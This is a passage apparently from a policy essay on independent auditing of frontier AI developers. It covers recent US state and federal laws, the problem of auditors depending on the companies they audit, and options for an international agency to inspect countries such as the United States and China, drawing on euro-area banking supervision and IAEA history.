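- **Illinois** passed the first American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.
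- **California** has two new laws. CIO Dive reports that one establishes how verification organisations can check AI systems against state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. The first version of the verification bill, in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits.
- **Congress** has a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which the Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
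- **Virginia** has told officials to study whether licensed verification organisations are feasible, DLA Piper (2026) notes.

The Illinois law has two gaps. Its fines are small, with a maximum for a first violation of $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) also explains that the audits test whether companies keep to their own standards, so a developer with a vague safety plan could pass more easily than one with a demanding plan. An international agency could fill this second gap by writing a common standard for the auditors.

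A more general problem is that auditors depend on the companies that hire them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The usual auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

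An AI agency could copy all three changes, although random assignment would be difficult with so few competent auditors. The FRONTIER Act would give organisations that verify models a different, strong incentive to report problems. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out.

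Even honest auditors have technical limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the developer, but the top two are not yet feasible. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Private auditors would be especially useful for a developer that works in several countries. One firm could audit the whole company, from its legal seat to its data centre, and each regulator could rely on the same report. This would reduce the risk that every regulator assumes another has checked the whole company.

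### A home state that refuses inspectors

The hardest case for all four designs is a country, such as the United States or China, that has leading developers and will not give international inspectors access to them.

Monitoring on request does nothing here, because the country will not ask for it. Trager and colleagues mention that other states could make such monitoring a condition of trade. They expect this to be controversial, since it would apply foreign rules inside another country, and they warn that it might make the ordinary certificate less attractive. A country that had passed its audit could still be unable to sell its models to those states.

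Such a country would give up the most under a design that divides developers by importance, because the agency would take over supervision of the companies its government most wants to protect. Euro-area governments accepted this for their banks during a debt crisis, but in return they agreed in June 2012 that their rescue fund could put money directly into struggling banks once a single supervisor was in place. An AI agency has no obvious equivalent to offer the United States, which already has the best chips and many of the best models.

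Sampling requires less, particularly if inspectors only repeat agreed tests. The government could still refuse, or exempt any laboratory with military work. The agency could treat a refusal as a failed audit, but that would bring back the problem of punishing a great power.

Accredited auditors have the best chance of gaining access to American laboratories. American citizens with security clearances could examine a laboratory under American law, and the agency would approve their firm without entering the laboratory itself. The two federal proposals suggest that some members of Congress are comfortable with private examiners, although Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers.

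China might not accept an arrangement that satisfied the United States, because it would have to rely on American auditors. The agency could not repeat their work without the access that the United States had refused. China could offer little reassurance in return, because it is a major producer of frontier systems where, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, independent assessment lags. Firms from countries that both governments trust could help, if any such firms exist. Using accredited auditors would avoid the objection to foreign officials, but rivals would still have little reason to believe the results.

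### Should certification come first?

Certification would give later inspectors an account of a country's chips and large training runs to check, because the country would need one to pass the audit. The ECB also built on existing authorities, and its joint teams still rely on those authorities' staff.

In the 1960s, before national accounts of nuclear material became a standard requirement in the early 1970s, the IAEA inspected individual reactors, often because the country that supplied the reactor or its fuel insisted. Countries that export chips could similarly insist on inspections at the data centres they supply, before the buyers' countries have competent regulators. This would work on countries that import chips, but not on the United States, which would be setting the terms.

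Certifying states first risks turning domestic regulators into an obstacle to international inspection. A regulator with a good certificate, a large staff and close relations with its developers has much to lose from an outsider who might find its mistakes. Its government could also argue that inspection is unnecessary because the IAIO has already found the regulator competent.

European banking offers some support for this worry. National supervisors were supposed to cooperate voluntarily after the euro began, but in the crisis of 2008 each looked after its own country, according to a speech published by the ECB. Even then, governments gave a common supervisor power over their large banks only after the debt crisis that followed. Germany fought to keep its small savings banks under national control, and the €30 billion threshold leaves nearly all of them there. An AI agency should not rely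 on a disaster to persuade governments to give up power.

A similar question is which countries should start. Dario Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies in June 2026. Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that verification has to reach the places where the risks are, not just those where governments already trust each other. Friendly states could certify each other quickly, but they would have little need for intrusive checks, and their rules might be too weak for a rival that joined later.

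The best protection against entrenchment is probably to put sampling into the first agreement, with a fixed starting date. For example, auditors might only read files for the first two years, repeat two tests per country in the third, and choose a developer to visit from the fifth. Domestic regulators would have time to prepare and would know from the start that auditors would check their work. A government that later opposed sampling would have to persuade the other members to remove the clause. If the first agreement had no such clause, supporters of inspection would have to negotiate a new one against opposition from regulators who had grown used to working alone.
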